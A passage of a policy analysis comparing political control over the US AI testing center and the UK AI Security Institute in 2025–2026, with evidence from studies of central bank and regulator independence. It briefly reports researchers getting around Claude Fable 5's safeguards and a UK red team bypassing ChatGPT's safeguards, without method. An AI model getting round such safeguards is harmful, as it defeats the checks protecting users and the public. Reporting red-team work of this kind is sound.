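On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before a wider release. The center had been doing such testing for almost two years. But the order told the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design a classified test of the models' hacking abilities. The Commerce Department would only be consulted. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*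 (2026) argues that Treasury lacks the expertise to lead such work, and that the cybersecurity agency has lost a third of its staff under Trump. Some officials told The Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

A week later the Journal reported that White House officials, including Cairncross, had told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials worried that criminals could use the newest models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed report on what a model can break into could indeed help an attacker choose which model to use, but officials could have removed the dangerous details and let the center publish its conclusions. They called the halt a pause, and it was still in force in November.

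Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on June 26, asking them to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He supported the administration's security aims and wanted the National Security Agency and the center to work together, but he argued that open findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Budd belongs to the president's own party and appealed to American competitiveness, but his letter did not restart publication.

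By then the center had been close to a major decision but had little effect on it. On June 9 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected organizations working on cyber defense. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and on June 12 Lutnick told Anthropic that it would need an export license before any foreigner could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

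In this case the center was about as well placed in the government hierarchy as it could be, because its host ministry made the decision. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Yet Transformer found that these evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which it attributes to a struggle among people with access to the president, including David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser; Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary; and several business leaders.

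Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave Congress a different account in July. Asked whether a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the restrictions, he said they were based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said the center was responsible for such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not conducted a review, and said the law did not require one.

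Kessler had an obvious reason to describe a controversial decision as a technical one. His account is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the center's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the center thought that of the original safeguards, its evaluation was probably not the reason for the restrictions. Anthropic has its own interest in the matter, and the center could have settled the question by publishing its results. But it had stopped publishing, so the public learned its opinion from the company it had tested.

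The center may have had more influence on the decision to lift the restrictions than on the decision to impose them. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. A favorable test of the new filter would have made lifting them easier to defend. But Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles were also pressing the Commerce Department to restore access, so officials might have lifted the controls anyway. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Transformer describes the center's part in that decision as peripheral too.

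### Closer still, under a new name

Fall resigned on July 20, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department had not described it that way in April. Arvind Raman, who had become head of the center's parent institute three weeks earlier, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

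In September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The order led to the center's second new name in 16 months. The next month Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, which reports directly to him and Wiles, to coordinate federal work on the technology. Its four leaders come from national intelligence, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None comes from the center or the Commerce Department, although the force will deal with the AI companies for which the center is supposed to be the main contact.

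The plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, became public in the same month. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. This is the argument for engagement, and the events of June support it. The testers worked for the department that issued the restrictions, but most of the people who settled the matter worked outside it.

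News of informal reporting to a White House office emerged in November. Supporters hope the arrangement will bring prominence and money. Critics fear that findings will be altered or muted, and that judgments on matters as serious as biological weapons will be politicized. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

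The critics can cite the center's muting, which began in June on the instructions of officials including one of its two new supervisors. They can't yet point to an altered finding, but outsiders would struggle to detect one without published findings. An informal arrangement also makes responsibility harder to trace. If a report disappears, the commerce secretary could tell members of Congress that the White House made the decision, and the White House could then refuse to answer their questions.

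There is a little evidence to support the hope that the center will gain prominence. The White House has given it a role in the voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and Transformer had heard that this role would be "crucial". The hope for more money has weaker support because Congress, not the president, appropriates the center's budget. Members who already suspect that the center has become an arm of the White House may be less willing to increase its funding.

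### The UK institute: a narrower remit and a shorter walk to Downing Street

The British government changed its institute's name and remit a few months before the Americans did. Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change, but his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. When Sunak founded the institute, he had promised it would examine every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers.

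Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained his reasons. The AI abilities that matter most to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months, and he thought the public expected a body like the institute to focus on the gravest risks. Other programs in his department would deal with bias. He had also "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from, and had set up a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

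Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, feared that nobody would now deal with a range of harms the government had promised to address. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, and warned that neglecting such problems could turn the public against AI. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a downgrade of ethics. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the possible attention to military uses of AI. But she worried that superficial checks in the name of security would pass systems that were not ready, and she wanted the evaluations insulated from partnerships with industry.

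Kyle's answer to the charge of neglect was fair, since a small institute can't study everything. The two programs he named would support new ways to reduce bias and promote the safe adoption of AI. As he described them, though, neither would have government scientists test the most advanced models for bias, as the institute does for biological weapons risks.

This was ministerial control, and it closely resembled what Lutnick did four months later. The minister chose a new name, removed a subject and gave instructions about what to test. The British change seems to have been milder in practice, though. The institute still studies how AI can manipulate people, and in 2025 it published research showing that chatbots can shift political opinions, according to The New York Times. A minister who wanted the institute to avoid every politically awkward subject would probably have stopped that research.

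Over the next 18 months the institute's leaders moved between testing and the center of government. From August 2025 Leung divided her time between the institute and Downing Street, where she advised Keir Starmer, and reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Her new job included helping Britain profit from AI and preparing for its effects. Ollie Ilott, the founding director, was promoted in the science ministry that month. The government page *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* lists both "AI opportunities" and the institute among his responsibilities, so the official above the testers also had to consider growth.

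Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, replaced Ilott as interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* predicted that the appointment would strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence services. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and Henry de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI until July 2024 and led the setting up of the institute, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

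The institute therefore had three directors in about a year, almost as much turnover as at the US center. But one British director left for a promotion and another returned to an old employer, and there is no report that a minister removed anyone over a past employer or an unwelcome finding. A Conservative prime minister's adviser also got the top job under a Labour government, which suggests ministers valued his experience and connections more than party loyalty.

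### From test results to ministers' letters

The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that advises the country on cyber defence, and with the Defence Ministry's laboratory on scientific abilities that could have military uses. These ties help its findings reach people who can use them, and the best example came in April 2026.

Anthropic had announced an early version of Mythos but did not release it publicly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The UK institute, the only government body outside the United States to get access for testing, published its findings six days after the announcement. On April 15, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, warned British businesses in an open letter that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare skill (Kendall and Jarvis 2026,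 *AI cyber threats*). The head of the National Cyber Security Centre published his own warning at the same time. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) connects the ministers' letter to the institute's finding that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model the institute had tested before.

The institute quickly published useful findings, but it is less certain that it changed a decision. Anthropic had already said publicly that the model was dangerous, so ministers might have written the letter without the institute's tests. Independent testing at least meant that they did not have to rely on the company's word. But a warning letter is easy for a government to send, and an expensive or unpopular decision based on a finding would have been better evidence of influence.

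*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, sent on November 29, 2026, came closer to influencing policy. The institute's director and chief strategy officer, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), signed it. They warned that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that systems which improve themselves without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". They saw no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

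According to Inc. Russia, a Russian business news site, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 percent of the company's research tasks in August 2026, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The site also reports that the average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour working days a day. The institute itself had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. De Zoete and Burnikell admitted that many of the statistics on research were the developers' own estimates, and that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress.

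The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham quoted their main conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day, including the words "though remain highly uncertain", a kind of qualification politicians often drop. Later in the session he was less careful and told the MPs that the world was already at the tipping point, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. A prime minister who has made AI safety the main goal of his G20 presidency has a reason to play up the danger, whereas debates about closeness usually concern ministers who play it down. Because the letter was public, anyone could check his words against it.

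Burnham announced his new AI Cabinet Committee on the same occasion, but he had plenty of reasons to act besides the letter. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on November 28, the day before the date on the letter. An attack that he said had used AI tools had just forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline. Governments also usually take time to design a Cabinet committee. The letter was probably the latest part of a longer conversation with the institute, and that conversation may have mattered more than the four-page public letter.

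The commitments were modest compared with the warning. 10 Downing Street promised to seek an international agreement and to pass a bill on cyber defenses, but it announced no binding limits on the development of advanced models. The institute plans to draft voluntary standards for monitoring such models and for making automated research more transparent. Its leaders got the prime minister's full attention and helped shape what he said, but by early December they had gained no new power over the companies they were worried about.

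Closeness to Downing Street is also of limited help to the institute elsewhere. It could not prevent the interruption in access that September. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* notes that MPs asked Burnham then about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. Closeness may also have made the institute less attentive to Parliament. That same month, Byrne was still waiting for the meeting his committee had requested in July.

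### How far apart the two budgets are

Some of the difference between the two bodies may come from money. Journalists' estimates of the funding gap vary because they include different things. The Associated Press puts the center's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the center's funding. The New York Times compares the center's $10 million with £360 million for the institute, which would be a ratio of about 48 to one.

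The Times converts £360 million to about $480 million, or $1.33 to the pound. At that rate the institute's £66 million a year is worth $88 million.

| Comparison | UK institute | US center | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly budget, without the loan | $88m | $10m | 8.8 to 1 |
| Funding in 2026, with half of the loan | $88m | $15m | 5.9 to 1 |
| British total against one American year | $480m | $10m | 48 to 1 |

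The first two ratios fit what the Associated Press and Transformer reported, allowing for rounding and exchange rate changes. They differ because Transformer counts half of the center's two-year, $10 million loan. The ratio of 8.8 is a better guide to each country's regular spending than 5.9, which better reflects what each body could spend in 2026. The last ratio is misleading because £360 million would cover the institute's current budget for more than five years.

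The loan also slightly strengthens the case for engagement. It came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology, so the center got it without waiting for Congress to raise its regular budget. But a loan of $5 million a year for two years is a poor substitute for an appropriation, and even with the $20 million in the House bill, the center's budget would be less than a quarter of the British one.

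The difference in staff is smaller. Transformer says the UK institute has more than three times as many people as the center. The Times counted roughly 100 employees at the institute in May 2026, while the institute reports more than 100 technical staff alone. Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the appointment of an institute strategist, describes the institute's growth "from dozens to hundreds". Policy and operations staff probably account for some of the difference between these counts. The center has at most 33 people if the British total is 100, or 66 if it is 200.

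A larger staff can test more models and answer more questions from ministers. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the UK institute found and none that the US center found. The difference could reflect the number of testers, or how much the Americans could disclose, more than either body's relations with politicians. A lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, since Transformer describes the center's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington.

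### Three outcomes in four episodes

| Episode | Did ministers consult the testers? | Did the testers change the decision? | Were they free to publish? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US restrictions on Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Yes | Probably not at the start; possibly at the end | No |
| New British name and remit, February 2025 | Unclear | No sign of it | Yes, on the subjects that remained |
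| British tests of Mythos, April 2026 | Yes | They may have prompted a public warning | Yes |
| British letter to the prime minister, November 2026 | Yes | Possibly | The prime minister asked them to |

Consultation is the most common outcome, but the American case shows that it can have little effect. A changed decision is the rarest, at least as far as outsiders can see. The clearest examples in either country involve companies rather than ministers, because a change to a product shows that a finding had an effect. Xander Davies, who leads the British team that attacks models' safeguards, told the Times that when his team finds a weakness, the company tries to fix it and reports back. The team recently got around the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. These fixes depend on technical skill and access to models, though Sunak's meeting with the company heads first made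 that access possible.

The two bodies differ most in their freedom to publish, but this difference does not depend simply on how close each is to politicians. The UK institute has been close to prime ministers since it began and still released its findings on Mythos within a week. The US center published less as the White House became more involved. Politicians' wishes seem to have mattered more than their closeness to the testers. The UK institute's freedom is also incomplete, because it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. In November it released its letter at Burnham's request, which gives outsiders little evidence of what would have happened if he had asked it to keep the letter private.

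### Why two bodies can't settle the argument

The British body has several times more money than the American one, works under a different constitution and has had prime ministers who wanted to lead on AI safety. Any of these could explain why ministers seem to listen to it more. A British prime minister with a majority can usually get a decision through the Cabinet and Parliament, so persuading the prime minister may be enough. In Washington, several departments and White House offices compete for the president's support, and Congress controls the money, so the American body could persuade the commerce secretary and still not get the decision it wants.

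The leaders' opinions of AI are an even bigger problem for the comparison. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax and said that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. Burnham had decided to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. A leader who already worries about AI is more likely both to keep testers close and to act on their warnings, so closeness can seem to give testers influence even if it has no effect.

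Testing bodies that are close to their countries' leaders can appear more influential even if closeness has no effect, because leaders who worry about AI may both keep their testers close and act on more warnings. Suppose ten countries have testing bodies, and five of their leaders worry about AI. Four of the worried leaders keep their testers close, but only one of the other five does. Suppose also that worried leaders act on 80 percent of warnings and the others on 20 percent, however close the testers are. On average, leaders would then act on 68 percent of warnings from close bodies and 32 percent from distant ones.

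Comparing the same body before and after it moved closer avoids some of these difficulties. From April 2026 the White House supervised the US center more closely, while the president, the constitution and the center's small budget stayed the same. The center then lost its right to publish and gained no influence that outsiders could see. This is better evidence for the critics than any comparison with Britain. But the newest models also became much better at hacking that spring, which gave the White House a reason both to take a closer interest and to keep results secret. Britain's testers faced the same models and kept publishing, though the models' developers are American, and Washington may have had more secrets to protect. Supporters of engagement can also say that the center did not become very close to the White House until the autumn, and that a few weeks is too short a trial.

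Failures are also easier to see in the US than in Britain. Much of what people know about the US center comes from officials who spoke anonymously because they were unhappy, or feared for colleagues who still work there. The UK institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and many accounts of its successes come from the institute, ministers or former staff. A British minister who persuaded a friendly director to soften a report would leave very little evidence. The most useful test of the institute's independence would be a finding that embarrassed a prime minister, such as a serious flaw in a model the government had just bought or praised. By December 2026 the institute had not publicly faced such a test.

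## Whether legal independence changes results: central banks, utilities and government programs

Researchers have compared dozens of central banks, utility regulators and government programs, some with far more legal protection than others, to find out whether the protected ones do better. They often do, but it is harder to say whether the law is the reason.

### Central banks

The argument that governments can't be trusted to keep their own promises came largely from monetary policy, so central banks are the natural place to test it. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their inflation figures cover 1955 to 1988, according to Mankiw's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Where politicians controlled the central bank, inflation tended to be higher and less steady,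 but growth, unemployment and real interest rates differed little. Supporters of independence can take encouragement from this, since low inflation didn't seem to harm the rest of the economy. However, with only 16 countries, a few unusual ones could account for much of the pattern.

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) covered up to 72 countries, 51 of them developing, from 1950 to 1989. They scored 16 legal features of each central bank's charter from 0 to 1, such as the governor's term, who has the final say when the bank and the government disagree, and how much the bank may lend to the government. Because practice can differ from the charter, they also counted how often each country changed its governor and asked specialists in 23 countries how the bank really worked.

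To stop a few countries with runaway inflation from dominating the results, the study measured inflation as the share of its value that money lost in a year. At 100 percent inflation, money loses half its value. In rich countries, stronger legal protection for the central bank went with lower inflation. For the 1980s, West Germany scored 0.69 on legal independence and Belgium 0.17. The estimate implies that if a country with West Germany's score had 5 percent inflation, an otherwise similar country with Belgium's score would have about 8.6 percent. Inflation in that decade averaged 5 percent in Belgium and 3 percent in West Germany, so other factors clearly mattered too.

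In developing countries, the central bank's charter made no visible difference to inflation, but the turnover of governors did. By the same kind of calculation, a country that replaced its governor every two years instead of every five would have inflation of about 21 percent instead of 10. A charter could be a poor guide to a bank's actual independence. Argentina's gave the governor a four-year term, but by custom governors offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about a year on average.

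The turnover result has two weaknesses. Governors can lose their jobs because of high inflation, so some of the turnover may be a result of inflation rather than a cause. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover in one decade predicted more inflation in the next, and that high inflation also predicted more turnover. The result also depends on countries with very high inflation. When Sturm and De Haan (1999) left them out, turnover no longer mattered in developing countries, but the legal measures began to.

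Cukierman and colleagues split their legal score into its parts and found that limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result in rich countries. The rules on the governor's appointment, term and dismissal added nothing that they could detect. A lending limit directly blocks what a government is tempted to do, which is to pay its bills with new money. The nearest equivalent for an AI testing body would be a rule against withholding or rewriting test results. This is only an analogy, but it favors protecting the body mainly through a duty to publish rather than through job security for its director.

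### Other explanations for low inflation

Posen (1995) argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* that a law granting central bank independence needs a group willing to defend it, and that the financial sector is the most important such group. Where financial firms opposed inflation and had the political strength to act, the country got both an independent central bank and low inflation. If so, a country that copied the law without having such a lobby might see no lasting change in inflation.

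If Posen is right, the prospects for AI testing bodies are worse than the central bank figures suggest. Banks are powerful, and on his account they wanted the low inflation that independent central banks were meant to deliver. The most powerful companies in AI are the developers, and an unwelcome finding usually costs them money. Insurers and companies that buy AI models have more reason to want honest tests, but so far they have not formed a lobby comparable to the banks'.

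The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* similarly objects that these studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation, not the ultimate one. It also questions how researchers turn legal clauses into numbers, and criticizes some samples for mixing periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, in which central banks perform very differently.

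Comparing countries before and after central bank reforms, Acemoglu and colleagues (2008) found that the reforms lowered inflation where politicians faced moderate constraints, but did little where constraints were strong or weak. A plausible explanation is that strongly constrained politicians already avoided inflationary policies, while weakly constrained ones ignored the new law. This is in some tension with the earlier finding that charters mattered in rich countries, which mostly have strong constraints. It suggests that other features of those countries, rather than their charters, explain some of that pattern.

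Acemoglu and colleagues also found that government spending tended to rise where reform reduced inflation, which they call a seesaw effect. Politicians who had lost one way of pleasing their supporters may have turned to another. A minister who can no longer alter an AI body's findings could likewise narrow its remit or give the sensitive work to someone else.

Politicians can also get around an independence law through appointments. Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues (2024), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to judge why governments chose particular governors. They found that political motives have become more common since the 1980s, especially after major reforms meant to keep politicians out. This makes sense, because ministers who can't instruct or dismiss a governor have more reason to care who gets the job. Politically motivated appointments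 were also associated with worse inflation and less financial stability, but this is a correlation, and governments may be more inclined to appoint loyalists when their country is already in trouble.

### Telephones, electricity and competition

Utility regulation has the same commitment problem. Once private companies have built power stations, a government can win votes by holding prices down. An independent regulator is supposed to reassure investors that this won't happen.

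Cubbin and Stern (2006), in *The Impact of Regulatory Governance and Privatization on Electricity Industry Generation Capacity*, tested this in 28 developing economies from 1980 to 2001. Countries with a regulatory law and better-governed regulators had more generation capacity, even after controlling for privatization, competition and lasting differences between countries. But governments that pass electricity laws often make other changes in the same years, and the controls cannot account for all of them.

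Telecommunications offer a more direct test of political interference. When European countries opened their telephone markets, new companies had to pay the old national operator to connect calls to its network. A government that still owned shares in the operator gained from high fees. Edwards and Waverman (2006) studied these fees in 15 EU countries, using data from 1997 to 2003. The fees were higher where the state owned more of the operator, but rules that made the regulator more independent weakened the link. This is some of the best evidence that insulation works, because the rules had an effect where governments had an obvious motive to interfere.

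However, Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies*, point out that Edwards and Waverman counted a regulator as more independent if it had greater powers to intervene in disputes over these fees. A regulator can have such powers and still take orders, or lack them and be free to say what it likes. If these powers partly explain the telecoms result, a body that can only advise should expect less from independence alone.

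LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports that the independence of competition agencies, which police cartels and mergers, had no significant effect on foreign investment or inflation, even after allowing for many economic and institutional differences. However, both outcomes are only loosely connected to an agency's daily work. An agency could break up several cartels without noticeably changing national inflation.

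An independent regulator can also be wrong. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which had more than 2,500 staff and considerable independence in law and in practice. It still failed to prevent the financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up.

### Appointees and career managers

An AI testing body looks more like a government program than a central bank. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) studied 614 American federal programs that the White House budget office had graded under George W. Bush. Officials answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each program's purpose, planning, management and results. These answers determined a score from 0 to 100, with results counting for half. Lewis then looked up who ran the bureau responsible for each program.

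Programs under political appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower than those under career civil servants, after allowing for the type of program, its budget and other differences, though the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. A gain of 5 or 6 points would move a program from the 5th percentile to the 10th.

The managers' backgrounds may explain the difference. Career managers had been in their posts for 38 months on average, compared with 20 for appointees who had needed Senate approval. Of the career managers, 71 percent had worked in the bureau before running it, compared with 25 percent of those appointees. Longer service and experience in the bureau were associated with higher scores. Appointees had slightly more education and much more experience in private management, but neither was associated with better performance. This is a mild warning about running the US center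 with experts on short "tours of duty", though Lewis studied managers, not technical staff.

Lewis's study also found that programs whose bureau chief served a fixed term, a form of legal protection, scored 11 to 12 points higher, about twice the gap between appointees and career managers. But only around 7 percent of the programs had such a chief, and these bureaus may have been unusual in other ways, since Congress presumably had a reason to protect them.

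The scores may be biased because the president's own staff awarded them. Programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, which might reflect the graders' politics. Lewis argues that any bias would probably favor the president's appointees, so the true advantage of career managers may be larger than the measured one. But when he replaced the points with the official grades, such as "effective" or "adequate", he could no longer rule out that the two groups performed equally well. Appointees may also get harder programs to run, although he found no statistical evidence that this explained the gap.

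A follow-up study, *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance* (Gallo and Lewis, 2010), covered 1,016 programs. Programs run by appointees from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or career professionals. So the problem may lie less in political appointment than in using jobs to reward supporters. An appointee who knows the field well could be a good head of an AI testing body.

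### Scoring a charter

To compare the legal protections of other regulators, Gilardi (2002) adapted the central bank index in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*. He asked 21 questions in five groups: the head of the agency, its management board, its relations with government and parliament, its money and organization, and its regulatory powers. He scored each answer from 0 to 1, averaged the scores within each group, and then averaged the five group scores, so the single question about powers counts for a fifth of the total.

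The UK institute is a useful case because no law sets out its status. The table gives its current score and the score it would have under a hypothetical law. That law would give the director a single six-year term with removal only for cause, give a management board the same protection, and state that the institute is independent.

| Gilardi's question | The institute today | Score today | Score under the imaginary law |
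| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Length of the director's term | No term in law | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| 2. Who appoints the director | The government | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3. Grounds for dismissal | No specific rule | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4. Ban on other government posts | No specific rule | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5. Reappointment | No limit in law | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 6. Independence required of the director | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
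| 7–12. The same six questions for board members | No board with legal protection | 0.00, 0.00, 0.33, 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.80, 0.00, 0.67, 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| 13. Independence stated in law | No | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 14. Obligations to the government | Fully accountable | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 15. Obligations to parliament | None of its own | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16. Who can overturn its decisions | The government | 0.00 | 0.00 |
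| 17. Source of its budget | The government | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 18. Control of its budget | The government | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 19. Control of its internal organization | The government | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 20. Control of staffing | Shared | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 21. Regulatory powers | Advice only | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The institute's five group averages today are 0.055, 0.055, 0.25, 0.125 and 0, for an overall score of about 0.10. Two of the answers are debatable. The institute gets credit for hiring its own staff, though only within limits that the civil service regulator sets, and it gets full marks on question 15 because ministers, not the institute, formally answer to Parliament. Scoring both as zero lowers the overall score to 0.02. For comparison, Gilardi gave Britain's energy regulator 0.64, its Food Standards Agency 0.41, and zero wherever a ministry did the regulating itself.

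The hypothetical law would raise the institute's score only to 0.29, partly because an advisory body cannot earn the fifth of the score that comes from regulatory powers. Hanretty and Koop think it is a mistake to count those powers. Among the 175 regulators they examined, neither the scope of an agency's powers nor the way its head was appointed was related to its formal independence. Without the question about powers, the institute would score 0.12 today and 0.36 under the law.

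The index would also need different questions to assess an AI testing body well. It gives no points for a duty to publish, a budget fixed for several years or a legal right to examine models, all of which matter a great deal to such a body. Under Question 15, the institute would lose points if it had to report to Parliament, even though a committee that can question the testers is one of the better defenses against a minister who wants to suppress a finding.

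### From the charter to practice

Even a well-designed score would measure only formal independence. Maggetti (2007) compared formal with actual independence in 16 Western European regulators. His measures of actual independence from politicians included how often people moved between politics and the agency, how much politicians influenced its budget and organization, and whether they made partisan appointments.

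Maggetti then asked whether formal independence was necessary or sufficient for independence in practice. Because both kinds of independence come in degrees, he used fuzzy-set analysis, which lets a regulator belong partly to the group of independent ones. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient. Gilardi and Maggetti give the examples of Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority, which were more independent than their charters suggested, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so.

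Legal protection may still help even if it doesn't guarantee independence. Among the same 16 regulators, a rise of 0.1 in formal independence went with a rise of about 0.04 in actual independence. With so few cases, the estimate is so uncertain that the real effect could be zero or several times as large.

Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied more agencies, in seven sectors and 17 Western European countries. They found that formal independence was an important influence on actual independence, as were respect for the rule of law and the number of political actors who have to agree before anyone can punish or reward a regulator. To cover so many agencies, they used a simpler measure of actual independence: how often the chief executive changed, and how often a change came within six months of a new government.

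Director turnover is easy to measure but can mislead in both directions. It would count against the US center, which went through directors quickly in 2026, but also against the UK institute, although one of its directors left for a promotion. A director who always does what ministers want might stay for decades and look very independent. Fixed terms and dismissal rules exist to keep directors in their jobs, so it is not surprising that they reduce turnover. Turnover doesn't show whether secure directors publish more unwelcome findings.

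Politicians may also respond to a protective law by finding new ways to exert influence. Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, describe how politicians in Europe gave regulators significant powers over markets such as energy and communications, then politicized those regulators. Something similar happened to central bank appointments after reform. Legal protection seems to need some continuing support from people who would object if ministers got around it.

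### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Governments publish inflation figures every month, and economists broadly agree on what they mean. If an independent central bank lets inflation rise too high, the public can see it within a year or so, whatever the bank claims. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI risk. A year without a disaster might mean that the testers did good work, that the models were never very dangerous, or that the country was lucky.

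This makes it hard for researchers to find out whether independence helps an AI testing body, and it weakens the case for granting a lot of independence. Voters can tolerate a central banker they can't dismiss partly because they can see the results. A protected AI testing body could become slow, or attached to an outdated theory of what is dangerous, and outsiders might not notice for years. Ordinary regulators have some of the same difficulty. Gilardi and Maggetti note that regulators' goals are much vaguer than a central bank's, and that attempts to measure regulators' performance have been inconclusive.

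A second difference is that central banks set interest rates and utility regulators set prices, so more independence can change their decisions immediately. Most AI safety bodies only advise. Suppose a law granting independence raises the chance that an unwelcome finding is published from 50 percent to 80 percent, and ministers act on 30 percent of published findings. The share of unwelcome findings that lead to action then rises from 15 percent to 24 percent, a gain of 9 percentage points. A body that could act on its own findings would gain 30 points. If the new distance from ministers made them act on only 19 percent of published findings, the share would fall back to about 15 percent.

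Other people can still use a finding that ministers ignore. None of the studies of central banks or utilities measured this benefit, so they can't show how large it is.

Government economic forecasters resemble AI safety bodies more closely than central bankers do. They produce technical judgments that politicians may dislike, and other people decide what to do with them. Lewis reviews several studies of forecasting agencies, with mixed results for insulation. Among American states, the most accurate forecasts came from agencies that combined political control with insulation, through either a politically appointed director and career staff, or a career director and staff whom superiors could easily dismiss. In the federal government, agency design made no difference to forecasts for the current year. The White House budget office was more optimistic than the less political Social Security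 Administration in some longer-range forecasts, but its optimism didn't vary with the number of political appointees.

The result for longer-range forecasts is suggestive, because wishful thinking is easiest when nobody can check it soon. Much of an AI testing body's work resembles such forecasts. Another team can check a finding that a model can break into a particular practice network by repeating the test the next day. But if testers predict that the next generation of models will probably be safe to release, ministers may make several irreversible decisions before anyone knows whether the prediction was right.

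## Safety bodies inside ministries that promote the industry: nuclear power, offshore oil and food

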